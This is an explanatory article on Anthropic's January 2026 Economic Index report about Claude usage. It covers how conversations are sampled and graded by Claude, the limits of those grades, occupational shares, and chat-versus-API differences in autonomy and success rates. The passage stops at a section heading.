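# Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report: how Claude is used across occupations and countries

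## What the Economic Index is and how this edition was made

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets on what people use Claude for. Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that read text and write replies. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a public purpose written into its charter. People use Claude in two main ways. They can chat with it at Claude.ai, or they can have software send it requests through the API, an interface for programs. Businesses can use the API to build Claude into their own systems and run it without anyone typing.

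For each edition, Anthropic takes a sample of this traffic, matches it to a US government list of work tasks, and counts the matches. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) states that the aim is to understand the economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare. The first edition came out in February 2025, and others followed in March and September 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's home page for the Index still gave 26 June 2026 as the date of its last update, so the June edition appears to be the newest.

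The editions differ in method. The September 2025 edition added a breakdown by place and a first look at API use. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling and began counting sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out with less supervision, so the June figures are not exactly comparable with earlier ones. The January 2026 edition, the fourth, changed what the Index measures by introducing five "economic primitives", basic measures of how people use Claude, such as how hard the task is and whether Claude succeeded at it (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*).

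### The sample

The fourth edition uses two random samples from 13 to 20 November 2025. One contains a million Claude.ai conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts (the free plan and the two paid plans for individuals). The other contains a million API records. Each record is one request and its reply, without the rest of the exchange, so the two samples are awkward to compare. Appel and colleagues treat the Claude.ai sample as mostly consumer use and the API sample as mostly business use.

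Those labels are rough. Many people use a personal Pro account for work, and the sample excludes Team and Enterprise, the chat plans Anthropic sells to organisations. The API sample covers only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so it leaves out companies that buy Claude through another firm's cloud service.

The report's unit of analysis is the conversation, so a heavy user can appear several times. Anthropic's earlier work suggests this has little effect, since sampling by user gave similar results. The researchers removed conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations.

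Most of the sampled conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the edition. Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, just after the sampling week, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The figures for success and time saved therefore mostly reflect a less capable model than Anthropic's later releases.

Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading. The previous edition used Sonnet 4, so any difference between the August and November 2025 results combines changes in how people used Claude with the effect of switching graders. Appel and colleagues note that different models can classify the same material differently, but describe the effect as modest.

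### From a conversation to a row in a table

In an invented example, the office manager of a dental practice pastes a spreadsheet formula into Claude.ai because the monthly totals are wrong. Claude rewrites it. The manager replies that the new formula breaks on blank cells, Claude corrects it, and the conversation ends.

Researchers see only totals and never read this exchange. Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, has Claude read each sampled conversation and answer a fixed list of questions about it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains what happens to the answers. If a question calls for a number or a choice from fixed options, the software tallies the replies. If it is open-ended ("what is the user asking for?"), Claude answers in a sentence. The software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar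 sentences getting similar numbers, and an algorithm groups the similar ones. Claude then writes a title for each group. The office manager's conversation would probably fall in a group about debugging and developing software, which held 147,984 of the million conversations.

These request clusters come from the conversations themselves. The second way of sorting uses existing task statements from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes the work of each occupation in such statements. Because there are nearly 20,000 of them, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the first edition, arranged them in a tree. Claude picks the best fit among the broad branches, then among the narrower branches below it, until it reaches a single task.

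The task matched to the broken formula might well be modifying software to correct errors. O*NET links that task to a software occupation in the group "Computer and Mathematical", so the request from a dental practice's office manager would be counted as software work.

Claude assigns each conversation one task, even when several would fit, and can answer "none" if no task is suitable. Handa and colleagues tried allowing more than one task per conversation and got very similar overall results.

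Anthropic applies a privacy filter as the last step. According to the notes to the web version of the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), each cell in the results, such as a country or one task within a country, must have at least 15 conversations and 5 separate accounts. Request clusters, whose titles Claude writes based on what people wrote, must have at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In the public files, Anthropic groups anything below these minimums under "not_classified".

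More than 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai meet the threshold of 15 conversations in a million (0.0015 percent), but for some of them the evidence comes from a handful of people in one week. That is enough to show that somebody uses Claude for a task, but it is weak evidence that an occupation does. This matters when the report calculates how much of each job Claude "covers".

### What Claude has to answer

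The five primitives are task complexity, skill level, purpose, AI autonomy and task success. Nine classifiers measure them. Each classifier is Claude answering a fixed question in a form that software can count.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates or judges | Average on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a competent professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| | Time needed when working with Claude | 15.4 minutes |
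| | Whether the conversation holds one task or several | 9% several |
| Skill level | Whether the user could have done the task without Claude | 88% yes |
| | Years of schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years |
| | Years of schooling needed to understand Claude's reply | 12.2 years |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19%, 35% |
| AI autonomy | How much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
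| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

For the office manager's conversation, Claude might estimate that the task would take forty minutes alone and five with AI help. It might also record that the conversation involved only one task, that the task was for work, that the user could have done it without AI, that the AI had little autonomy, and that the task was completed successfully.

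The schooling measure concerns the education needed to understand the text, which can be low even when the problem is hard ("why does this proof fail?" needs no degree to read). Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), which accompanies the public files, instead describes the same variable as the education required for the task. Appel and colleagues use the narrower meaning in their analysis. The documentation and the report also differ on who "could have done it alone". The documentation refers to a human in general, while the report refers to the user. This matters for tasks such as a tax return or a legal letter, which an expert could do alone but the user might not be able to.

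Alongside its new measures, the fourth edition keeps one from the first edition that sorts conversations into five types by how the user and Claude work together. The augmentation types are learning (the user asks for information or an explanation), task iteration (the two work on something together over several rounds) and validation (the user asks for feedback on work already done). The automation types are directive use (the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal exchange) and feedback loops (the user hands over a task but sends back corrections as needed). About 3 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 fit none of the five types.

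A feedback loop can be hard to distinguish from task iteration, although the two belong to different families. The office manager handed over a formula and reported one fault. A careful grader could defend treating that as delegation with a correction, which counts as automation, or as two parties improving a formula together, which counts as augmentation.

Neither family measures how much Claude gets to decide. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. Automation is high because the user gives one instruction and takes the result, but Claude's autonomy is low because the paragraph determines nearly everything about the translation. Augmentation could also involve high autonomy, for example if someone spends twenty messages building a game with Claude, commenting at every step, but lets Claude choose the rules and the design. For the June 2026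 edition, Anthropic rated different kinds of output on a 1-to-5 autonomy scale. Calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges rated lowest, and apps, games and presentations were among the highest.

A weakness of the autonomy scale is that scores barely differ between broad categories of use. In the November sample, software development and personal life management both scored 3.5, though they are very different uses of Claude.

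### How far to trust the answers

Claude's grading is hard to check because people generally may not read the conversations it graded. Users who send Anthropic feedback on a chat give staff permission to look at it, so Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of these chats. For the API, they used a mix of internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic. People who send feedback have probably just had an unusually good or bad reply. The report doesn't give the number of chats or how often Claude and the researcher agreed.

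The team tried several versions of each new question, reworked the weak ones and dropped those that stayed weak. The exceptions were the two time estimates, which came almost unchanged from earlier productivity research, where Anthropic had compared them with real software tasks. The team also tested whether having Claude write out its reasoning before answering helped. It helped substantially for the two time estimates and for autonomy, so the team kept the reasoning for those three only.

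The researchers were surprised that for some measures, including task success, a simple question agreed with the human ratings better than an elaborate one did. They don't explain why, but Anthropic's later guidance to outside researchers suggests a reason. A model that has to make a judgement will make one even when the conversation contains almost no evidence for it. A detailed success question with grades and sub-criteria requires several judgements where the chat may support only one, and each extra judgement is a chance to invent something. Any two graders are also more likely to agree on a coarse question, which raises the score without making either of them more accurate.

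Appel and colleagues therefore claim only "directional accuracy" for the nine classifiers, meaning that they put things in roughly the right order without necessarily getting the values right. If Claude rates one group of tasks at 14 years of schooling and another at 9, the first group is very likely more demanding, but 14 may not be the true number. The researchers suspect that Claude sets the schooling figure somewhat too low for many tasks. Random errors cancel out over a million conversations, but a consistent bias, such as a tendency to mark generously, would remain however large the sample.

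Comparisons between success rates are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Claude judged 61 percent of software conversations successful, compared with 78 percent of those about personal life management. Even that gap could mislead if Claude judges the two kinds of work differently. Faulty code tends to produce an error message, which the user pastes back into the chat, but bad advice about a household budget fails weeks later, so the conversation doesn't show the failure.

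The report also sometimes goes beyond its own claim. Its estimates of time saved and national productivity use the grader's actual values, so the grader must get the levels right as well as the direction.

The report's best outside check concerns schooling. For each occupation, the researchers averaged the years of education that Claude assigned to prompts matched to that occupation's tasks. They then compared these averages with the share of workers in the occupation who hold at least a bachelor's degree, using US labour statistics based on census surveys from 2022 and 2023. The two rise together, which is real evidence that the measure tracks something, though weaker than it may seem. The chart plots only the averages of twenty equal groups of the data, which hides how far individual occupations fall from the line. A grader that only recognised topics, giving legal questions a high number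 and retail questions a low one, would also pass this test.

### Limits that apply to every figure

Claude graded its own answers, and for most of this sample both the answers and the grades came from Sonnet 4.5. A model that misses a mistake while writing an answer may well miss it again while grading. The grader also sees only the transcript. If an office manager leaves after the second formula, it cannot tell whether the formula worked or the manager gave up. As Handa and colleagues pointed out in the first edition, usage data cannot show what people do with Claude's output afterwards.

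Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. When Anthropic surveyed them in spring 2026, roughly 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment. Women made up only 12 percent of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage data. The survey left out infrequent users and relied on voluntary responses, so it does not represent Claude's users exactly, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to who responded.

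The matching to occupations is also limited because it describes the task, not the person doing it. Handa and colleagues give the example of nutrition questions, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want to know what to eat. The problem is significant because Claude classed only 46 percent of the chat conversations as work, yet coursework and personal conversations are matched in the same way and count toward the same occupational totals. A high total for teaching tasks may therefore reflect many students. O*NET is also a fixed list, so a kind of work that exists only because of AI has no entry to match.

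### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes the aggregate results of each edition on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The January files give counts and percentages for each task, request cluster and interaction type. For most numerical measures, they also give the mean, median, spread and a confidence interval. The files break down the primitives by task, so a reader who doubts the occupational totals can check, for instance, how much of a given task's use was for work. An online appendix gives the exact wording of the classifier questions. Since July 2026, people have also been able to ask Claude about the Index data.

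Outsiders can therefore redo the calculations, regroup the tasks and dispute the wording, but they can't regrade the conversations because the files don't include them. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error and are calculated as if all of Claude's grades were correct.

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude usage: a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford psychology lab, and METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Anthropic kept the right to review the work for user privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and research accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings. It removed or edited between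 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the open-ended clusters in each study and told the researchers why. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

The pilot did not re-examine the November 2025 sample, so it did not audit the January figures. METR came closest to an audit when it compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two correlate. Anthropic's concessions about the tool are more useful to readers of the Index. Results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question, and errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over weeks. The outside groups could not do that, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with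 AI. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. One of Oxford's questions produced such poor results that Anthropic withheld all of them, because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt was the cause.

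## Which tasks and occupations Claude is used for

Fixing software errors was the most common task on both platforms in November 2025, at 6 percent of Claude.ai conversations and about 10 percent of API records. The ten most common tasks on each platform made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 32 percent of API records. More than 3,000 O*NET tasks appeared on Claude.ai in the sampling week, and those outside the top ten averaged roughly 250 conversations each out of a million.

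Both figures had risen. Anthropic puts the top-ten share on Claude.ai at 21 percent in January 2025 and 23 percent in August, and it has risen only one point since then, over a period when the grading model also changed. The API figure rose faster, from 28 percent in August. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the most valuable applications keep producing outsized economic value even as models get better at other things. A count of requests can't show that, because labeling one email counts as much as reviewing a bank's security code. The September 2025 edition offers some indirect support. Appel and colleagues found that the most common API tasks tended to cost more per request than the rarer ones, so businesses were evidently not choosing them because they were cheap.

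### The occupational mix

Of O*NET's 22 major occupational groups, "computer and mathematical" is by far the largest in Claude's traffic, and most of that traffic is coding. The group's share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 37 percent in January 2025 to a peak of 40 percent in March, then fell to 37 percent in August and 34 percent in November. Its share on the API rose from 44 percent in August to 46 percent in November.

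Education's share of Claude.ai conversations has grown in every edition, from 9 percent in January 2025 to 15 percent in November. Most of these conversations involve help with coursework or writing teaching materials. Claude classed 19 percent of conversations as coursework, more than the whole education group, so some coursework must be counted under other occupations. A programming assignment, for instance, would probably count as software work.

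The share for arts and media, which includes writing and editing, fell from 10.2 percent in January 2025 to 8.5 percent in August. It rose again in November as more people used Claude to edit copy and to write or polish fiction. The share for the natural and social sciences fell on both platforms.

The two platforms differ most in computing and education. These are the November shares among conversations and records that Claude matched to a task:

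| Occupational group | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 36% | 52% |
| Education and library | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 11% | 6% |
| Office and administrative support | 8% | 15% |

The computing figures in the table are higher than the 34 and 46 percent given above. The lower figures come from the first chapter of the January report and the higher ones from the second, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference in the report. The most likely reason is that the chapters divide by different totals. In its data documentation, Anthropic defines a group's share as a percentage of classified tasks, which would leave out conversations Claude couldn't match to a task. The first chapter seems to divide by all conversations.

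The sizes fit this explanation. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper that uses the Index's public files, count 929,714 conversations with a matching task in the February 2026 sample of one million. At that rate, 34 percent of all conversations would be 36 to 37 percent of the matched ones. For the API, about one record in nine would have to lack a task, which is plausible for single requests taken from longer exchanges.

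The choice of denominator affects the trend. If March's 40 percent was a share of matched tasks, the fair comparison is with 36 percent, and computing's share on Claude.ai fell by four points instead of six. Outsiders can't easily check this because the public files for the first two editions give percentages without counts.

### Office work on the API

Office and administrative tasks grew from 10 to 13 percent of API records between August and November 2025. Anthropic infers that businesses are increasingly automating routine back-office work such as email, document processing, customer records and scheduling.

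The largest of the report's example request clusters is writing personalised cold sales emails to other businesses, at 0.47 percent of API records. Analysing business emails and drafting replies accounts for 0.28 percent, building and maintaining invoice-processing systems for 0.24 percent, sorting emails under preset labels for 0.23 percent, and managing calendars and appointments for 0.16 percent.

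Together these examples make up about 1.4 percent of the traffic, which is only a small part of the office category. The invoice example also fits the category slightly poorly, because someone who asks Claude to build an invoice system is asking for software, and that system may then process the invoices without Claude.

A bigger problem is that the API sample counts requests, not companies. One large customer that starts using Claude to sort email could add many records in a week, and the published shares would look the same if a thousand small firms had each tried Claude instead. The inference may well be right. Three months later, Anthropic found that the share of API traffic for automated sales and outreach, which includes researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, had at least doubled, but that share is also measured in requests.

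### What a high concentration can mean

The top-ten figure is probably due partly to Claude being much more useful for a few tasks, mainly coding, than for everything else. It also depends on how O*NET divides up work and on who uses Claude.

The share of conversations in the top ten tasks depends partly on how O*NET divides work into tasks. For example, Appel and colleagues added up seven O*NET entries to find that debugging made up 13.3 percent of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025. The largest of the seven held only 3.8 percent. If O*NET had a single entry for debugging, the top-ten share would have been higher, even with no change in what people were doing.

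Two of those seven entries are near-duplicates, both about modifying existing software to correct errors. Between an earlier edition and August, the first rose from 2.5 to 3.8 percent and the second fell from 4.8 to 2.7 percent. Users had no obvious reason to shift from one to the other, so the change probably came from the new grading model choosing the first of two nearly identical descriptions more often. Small changes in the ranking of single tasks therefore mean very little, and the totals for whole occupational groups are safer to use.

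The group totals describe tasks, not the jobs of the people asking, and the two can differ widely. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, 23 percent of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks outside management.

Computing tasks don't always end in code. Someone who asks why a program crashes, for example, may well get an explanation instead. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic classified what each conversation produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of the output in chat and Cowork, explanations 17 percent, and documents and reports 15 percent. Computing tasks were roughly 30 percent of Claude usage at the time, but the gap between that share and the share of code is only suggestive, because the usage figure may cover more products than the output breakdown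 does.

Fan and Nguyen note that Claude's users have historically leaned more towards software engineering than those of competing assistants. A third of Claude.ai conversations are about computing, but the share across all chatbots is probably a good deal lower. Fan and Nguyen also point out that when Claude's use spreads into other occupations, AI may be spreading through the economy, or Anthropic may be winning the kind of customer that its competitors already had. Data from one company can't show which of these is happening.

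The amount of coding on Claude.ai could have grown throughout 2025 even as its share of use fell, because the number of users has grown quickly. The shares have to add up to 100 percent, so coding's share would fall if other uses, such as homework and short stories, grew faster.

### February 2026: a wider spread of uses

The concentration of tasks on Claude.ai had been rising slowly, but it had fallen by February 2026. In the sample from 5 to 12 February, the top ten tasks made up 19 percent of conversations, down from 24 percent in November 2025. Almost all the tasks in this sample had appeared in earlier ones, so the drop came mainly from people spreading their use more evenly over existing tasks.

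| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten tasks, share of conversations | 24% | 19% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Average US wage attached to the task | $49.30 an hour | $47.90 an hour |

Anthropic gives several reasons. Some coding had moved from the chat product to the API. Students in some countries were on winter break during the sampling week, which would explain part of the drop in coursework. Sign-ups had also increased from around February, bringing in more casual users with questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Anthropic interprets this as a familiar adoption curve, in which early users come for a few valuable purposes such as coding and later users bring a wider range of tasks.

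The holidays explain only part of the rise in personal use. If students had used Claude less and nothing else had changed, coursework's fall to 12 percent would have raised the other two categories in proportion, work to about 50 percent and personal use to about 38 percent. Instead, work stayed at about 46 percent and personal use gained all the share that coursework lost, so personal use must have grown faster than work use for some other reason. People do use Claude for more personal things on weekends, but that doesn't explain the change because both samples ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday.

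New users are a more likely explanation. In the February data, 44 percent of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38 percent for people who had signed up a year earlier.

New users can lower overall concentration even though their own use is slightly more concentrated than that of people who joined earlier. The top ten tasks make up 22.2 percent of use among people who joined within the past six months, and 20.7 percent among those who joined before then. Each group has its own top ten, so combining the groups dilutes the share of each group's most common tasks. The combined figure is 19 percent, lower than either group's own.

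On the API, concentration barely moved, at 33 percent, even though coding made up a larger share of the traffic. Anthropic attributes this to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, which breaks a job into many small requests. Claude labels these as different tasks, so a growing amount of coding can be spread across the list, as with debugging.

Computing's share of Claude.ai use in February is unclear because Anthropic gives two conflicting figures. It puts the share at 35 percent, which would be no lower than in November. It also writes that the share had fallen by 18 percent since August, which would make it about 30 percent. The lower figure fits better with Anthropic's account of coding leaving the chat product and with the roughly 30 percent in the June edition, though the June figure also counts sessions in Anthropic's newer products.

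### What the wage figure measures

The average hourly wage attached to tasks fell by $1.40, or just under 3 percent. Anthropic calculates this average by matching each conversation to a task and looking up what US workers who do that task earn on average. The user's own earnings don't affect the figure, so a teenager who asks Claude to debug a game raises it. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in simple factual questions and a decrease in coding.

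Fan and Nguyen find the same trend over a longer period. They calculate that the usage-weighted average wage fell by 5.5 percent between January 2025 and February 2026, as use spread from software development into education, office work and sales. They don't conclude that AI is becoming less valuable, because the lower-paid occupations employ far more people than software does, and they estimate that the total value of the time saved rose while the wage per conversation fell.

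In June 2026, Anthropic still found that its newest users brought tasks associated with lower wages. Sampling for that edition was continuous, and the results show how much a single week can mislead. Personal use made up about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The November sample covered one ordinary week outside the US tax season, during term time, when students had coursework.

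## How chat use differs from API use

In November 2025, API users gave Claude more work tasks than chat users did, and they handed over a task in a single instruction twice as often. Claude judged far fewer API records than chat records successful.

| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Use for work | 46% | 74% |
| Directive use | 32% | 64% |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
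| Estimated time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The rest of Claude.ai use was personal (35 percent) or coursework (19 percent). Directive use and feedback loops, which both count as automation, together made up three quarters of API records and 45 percent of chats. Appel and colleagues also found that chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average and more often brought tasks they couldn't have done alone. The autonomy gap held at every level of schooling needed to understand the prompt.

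Appel and colleagues conclude that API customers concentrate on tasks that suit systematic automation, while people use Claude.ai for a wider range of tasks, including learning, creative work and personal help. Demanding tasks on the API include security analysis, software testing and code review, while those in chat more often involve instruction or several rounds of revision. This broad description is probably right, but the numbers in the table are not directly comparable.

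### One exchange out of many

Claude grades a chat as a whole, but an API record holds only one request and its reply, because requests reach Anthropic separately, with nothing to link them to earlier ones. Some records come from the middle of a longer session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the researchers have no reliable way to group customers' API requests into sessions.

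Suppose a programmer needs six exchanges to fix a bug. Claude asks for the error message, then proposes a fix that fails. It asks for a log file, proposes a second fix, repairs something the second fix broke, and writes a test that passes. On Claude.ai, this is one successful conversation. Through the API, it could produce six records, and a grader who saw them one at a time could reasonably mark three or four as unfinished. The job also has six chances to enter a random sample of requests, compared with one for a job that took a single request.

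This can have a large effect on the success rate. Imagine 100 jobs that all succeed in the end, of which 80 need one request and 20 need six, for a total of 200 records. If only the last record of each job looks complete, the measured success rate is 50 percent. The closeness to the API's actual rate of 49 percent is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here. A grader may also mark a middle step as successful if Claude did the small thing the request asked for. Still, the 49 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude fails at half the jobs businesses give it.

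The single-exchange format probably affects the other measures too. Time estimates would be shorter because each one covers a step instead of a whole job. Directive use would look more common because one request and one reply can't include the back-and-forth that defines task iteration and feedback loops. Autonomy would look lower because a single step usually leaves Claude less to decide than the whole job does.

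Appel and colleagues suggest another reason for the success gap: chat users can clarify what they want and correct Claude as they go. That probably explains part of the gap. The API success rate also falls faster as tasks get longer, but this fits both explanations, since long tasks need more correction and break into more records. Grading a sample of chats one exchange at a time would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic reports no such test.

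### Two kinds of request in the same chat product

Even within Claude.ai, the results also depend on why people use Claude. Appel and colleagues illustrate this with two of the request clusters, one about developing and debugging software and the other about managing personal life and everyday tasks.

| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 147,984 | 26,460 |
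| Use for work | 64% | 17% |
| Time for a person alone | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time with Claude | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| User could have done it alone | 82% | 96% |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Schooling needed to understand the reply | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
| Several tasks in one conversation | 8% | 10% |
| AI autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
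| Success rate | 61% | 78% |

Claude estimated that nearly everyone who asked for help with everyday life could have done the task themselves, so they mostly used Claude to save effort. It estimated that users could not have done almost one in five software requests themselves. Software requests would also have taken a person working alone nearly twice as long as everyday ones, and they failed more often. Appel and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude succeeds less often when tasks require more specialised knowledge.

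The comparison can't isolate the effect of purpose, because the subject varies with it. More than a third of the software conversations were not for work, and comparing them with the work-related ones would be a cleaner test. Even that test would be imperfect, because a student's programming exercise may have little in common with a bank's payment system.

The clusters help explain the gap in success rates between Claude.ai and the API. Success rates differ by 17 points between clusters, almost as much as the 18 points between platforms, so what people ask for clearly matters. But it can't easily explain the whole gap. If every API record had succeeded as often as the average software chat, the API's success rate would have been 61 percent, 12 points above the actual figure. The remaining difference could come from the single-exchange format or from having fewer chances to correct Claude.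 API coding could also be harder than coding in chat. The shorter time estimates for API tasks seem to count against that, but the single-exchange format also shortens those estimates.

### What "enterprise data" covers

Appel and colleagues also call the API sample "enterprise data". The news site iAfrica repeated the label, describing the sample as "1 million enterprise API calls".

The API sample counts requests rather than companies, so companies that send more requests weigh more heavily. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its autonomy study, which sampled about a million tool calls (single actions that an AI takes through other software, such as editing a file). That sample overrepresents work that involves many calls in a row.

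About a quarter of the API records were not for work. One likely reason is that businesses use the API to build products for consumers, such as homework apps for students. The sample also leaves out business use that goes through Anthropic's chat plans for organisations or through other firms' cloud services.

Despite the high directive share, people often appear to stay involved in Claude's work. In the autonomy study, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for highly complex ones. These figures are based on Claude's judgements from limited context, and they could be too low because a company's staff may review the output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

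### Do tasks move from chat to the API?

At the end of the January report, Anthropic suggests that tasks that prove automatable "may graduate from interactive chat to API deployment", a change that later editions might find. For example, an accounts clerk might start by pasting supplier invoices into Claude.ai and correcting the results. Once the results no longer need correcting, the firm's software could send every invoice straight to Claude. The clerk's part in the task would then shrink or disappear, which is why Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that a move from chat to the API may signal more imminent change in the jobs concerned.

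If tasks do move from chat to the API in this way, Claude should have been doing them reliably in chat beforehand, and API use should stay heavily automated as they arrive. The February 2026 data only partly support this idea.

As expected, coding's share rose in API traffic and fell on Claude.ai. Anthropic found that computing's share of API traffic had risen by 14 percent since August 2025, which would take it from 44 to about 50 percent of records. Anthropic's figures conflict on how far the Claude.ai share fell over the same period.

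But software conversations on Claude.ai had succeeded less often than the average chat in November. Newer models may have made coding more reliable by February, but the simpler explanation is that programmers had a better tool in Claude Code. Anthropic includes Claude Code traffic in the API sample and says it had grown into a large share of the total. In a study of sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic also notes that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. A programmer who switches from chat to Claude Code is still sitting at a computer giving instructions, so the switch differs from the example of the clerk's invoices.

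Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, so record counts also overstate how much coding has moved from Claude.ai to the API. A programmer who moves one job from Claude.ai to Claude Code removes a single conversation from the chat data and may add dozens of records to the API data. Computing's share of API records can therefore rise much faster than the amount of coding done through the API.

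The API's automation share fell, contrary to the hypothesis. In the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues put automation at 77 percent of API records and augmentation at 12 percent, in a sample from customers who accounted for about half of API use. The automation share was still about three quarters in November, but in February Anthropic found that it had "decreased sharply". The main text of the March edition gives neither a figure nor a reason for the decrease.

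Automation on the API fell sharply, but Anthropic writes in the same edition that augmentation rose only slightly, so many more records must have fitted none of the five interaction types. One would expect this if more of the sample came from the middle of Claude Code sessions. When a request contains one file's contents and Claude replies by asking to open another, the exchange is hard to classify as either delegation or collaboration. The fall in automation may therefore reflect a change in what the records contain more than a change in how businesses use Claude.

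The growth in automated sales outreach looks more like what Anthropic had in mind. Trading's share of API traffic also at least doubled between November and February. In these workflows, Claude monitored markets or positions, proposed specific investments and kept traders informed of market conditions.

However, Anthropic found these examples by searching for O*NET tasks that appeared at least 300 times in the February sample and had at least doubled since November. Three hundred records are only 0.03 percent of a sample of a million, so a task could qualify while remaining a tiny part of the traffic. Anthropic also doesn't show that people had first done these tasks in chat, or that they did them there less often afterwards. A firm that wants automated sales emails can build the system on the API without trying the task in chat first. So while these cases are good evidence that some automated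 uses of the API are growing, they are weak evidence that those uses moved there from chat.

### Claude Code sessions seen whole

Anthropic runs Claude Code itself, so it can link the requests in a session and compare complete sessions with complete conversations. It can't do this for most API traffic. The June 2026 edition found that people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. The average difference was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output shown. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

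About two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For example, people ask for much the same kinds of blog posts and articles in both settings. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same kind of output contained a single human prompt.

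The choice of model explains some of this, but probably not most. Opus, a more capable model class than Sonnet, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the autonomy gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic suggests that the product matters more than the model. That may be true, but people who already intend to hand over a whole job are more likely to open Claude Code.

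People can delegate more to Claude without paying less attention. In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving each action about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to approve fewer steps in advance and intervene when something goes wrong.

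The June result is the opposite of the January finding that API users gave Claude less autonomy than chat users. This may be partly because the January method graded one exchange at a time, so a long session in which Claude made most of the decisions would have looked like a series of small steps. The June comparison doesn't settle the question for the API as a whole, because Claude Code is only one source of API traffic. A task such as sorting emails under preset labels would leave Claude little to decide even if the grader saw the whole session.

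## How often Claude succeeds, and how success falls with difficulty

Claude's overall success rate was 67 percent on Claude.ai and 49 percent on the API, but results varied with the difficulty of the task. Anthropic measured difficulty by the schooling needed to understand the prompt and by the time a person would need to do the task without AI.

| Measure of difficulty | Platform | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks |
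|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Claude.ai | 70% (below high-school level) | 66% (college level) |
| Length | API | about 60% (under an hour) | about 45% (five hours or more) |

Success rates differ by only four points between prompts at the lowest schooling level, such as basic questions about products, and prompts at college level, such as developing an analysis plan. Software conversations succeeded 17 points less often than those about managing everyday life, although their prompts needed less than five extra years of schooling. Most of that gap must therefore come from something other than how hard the prompt is to read.

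Length made a bigger difference on the API. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

All these figures for success, schooling and time are averages for O*NET tasks with at least 100 conversations each, so a ten-minute bug fix and a two-day one can go into the same average. The results show that Claude fails more often at kinds of work that usually take longer, but they don't show directly how success changes when a particular job gets longer.

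### From a slope to a task horizon

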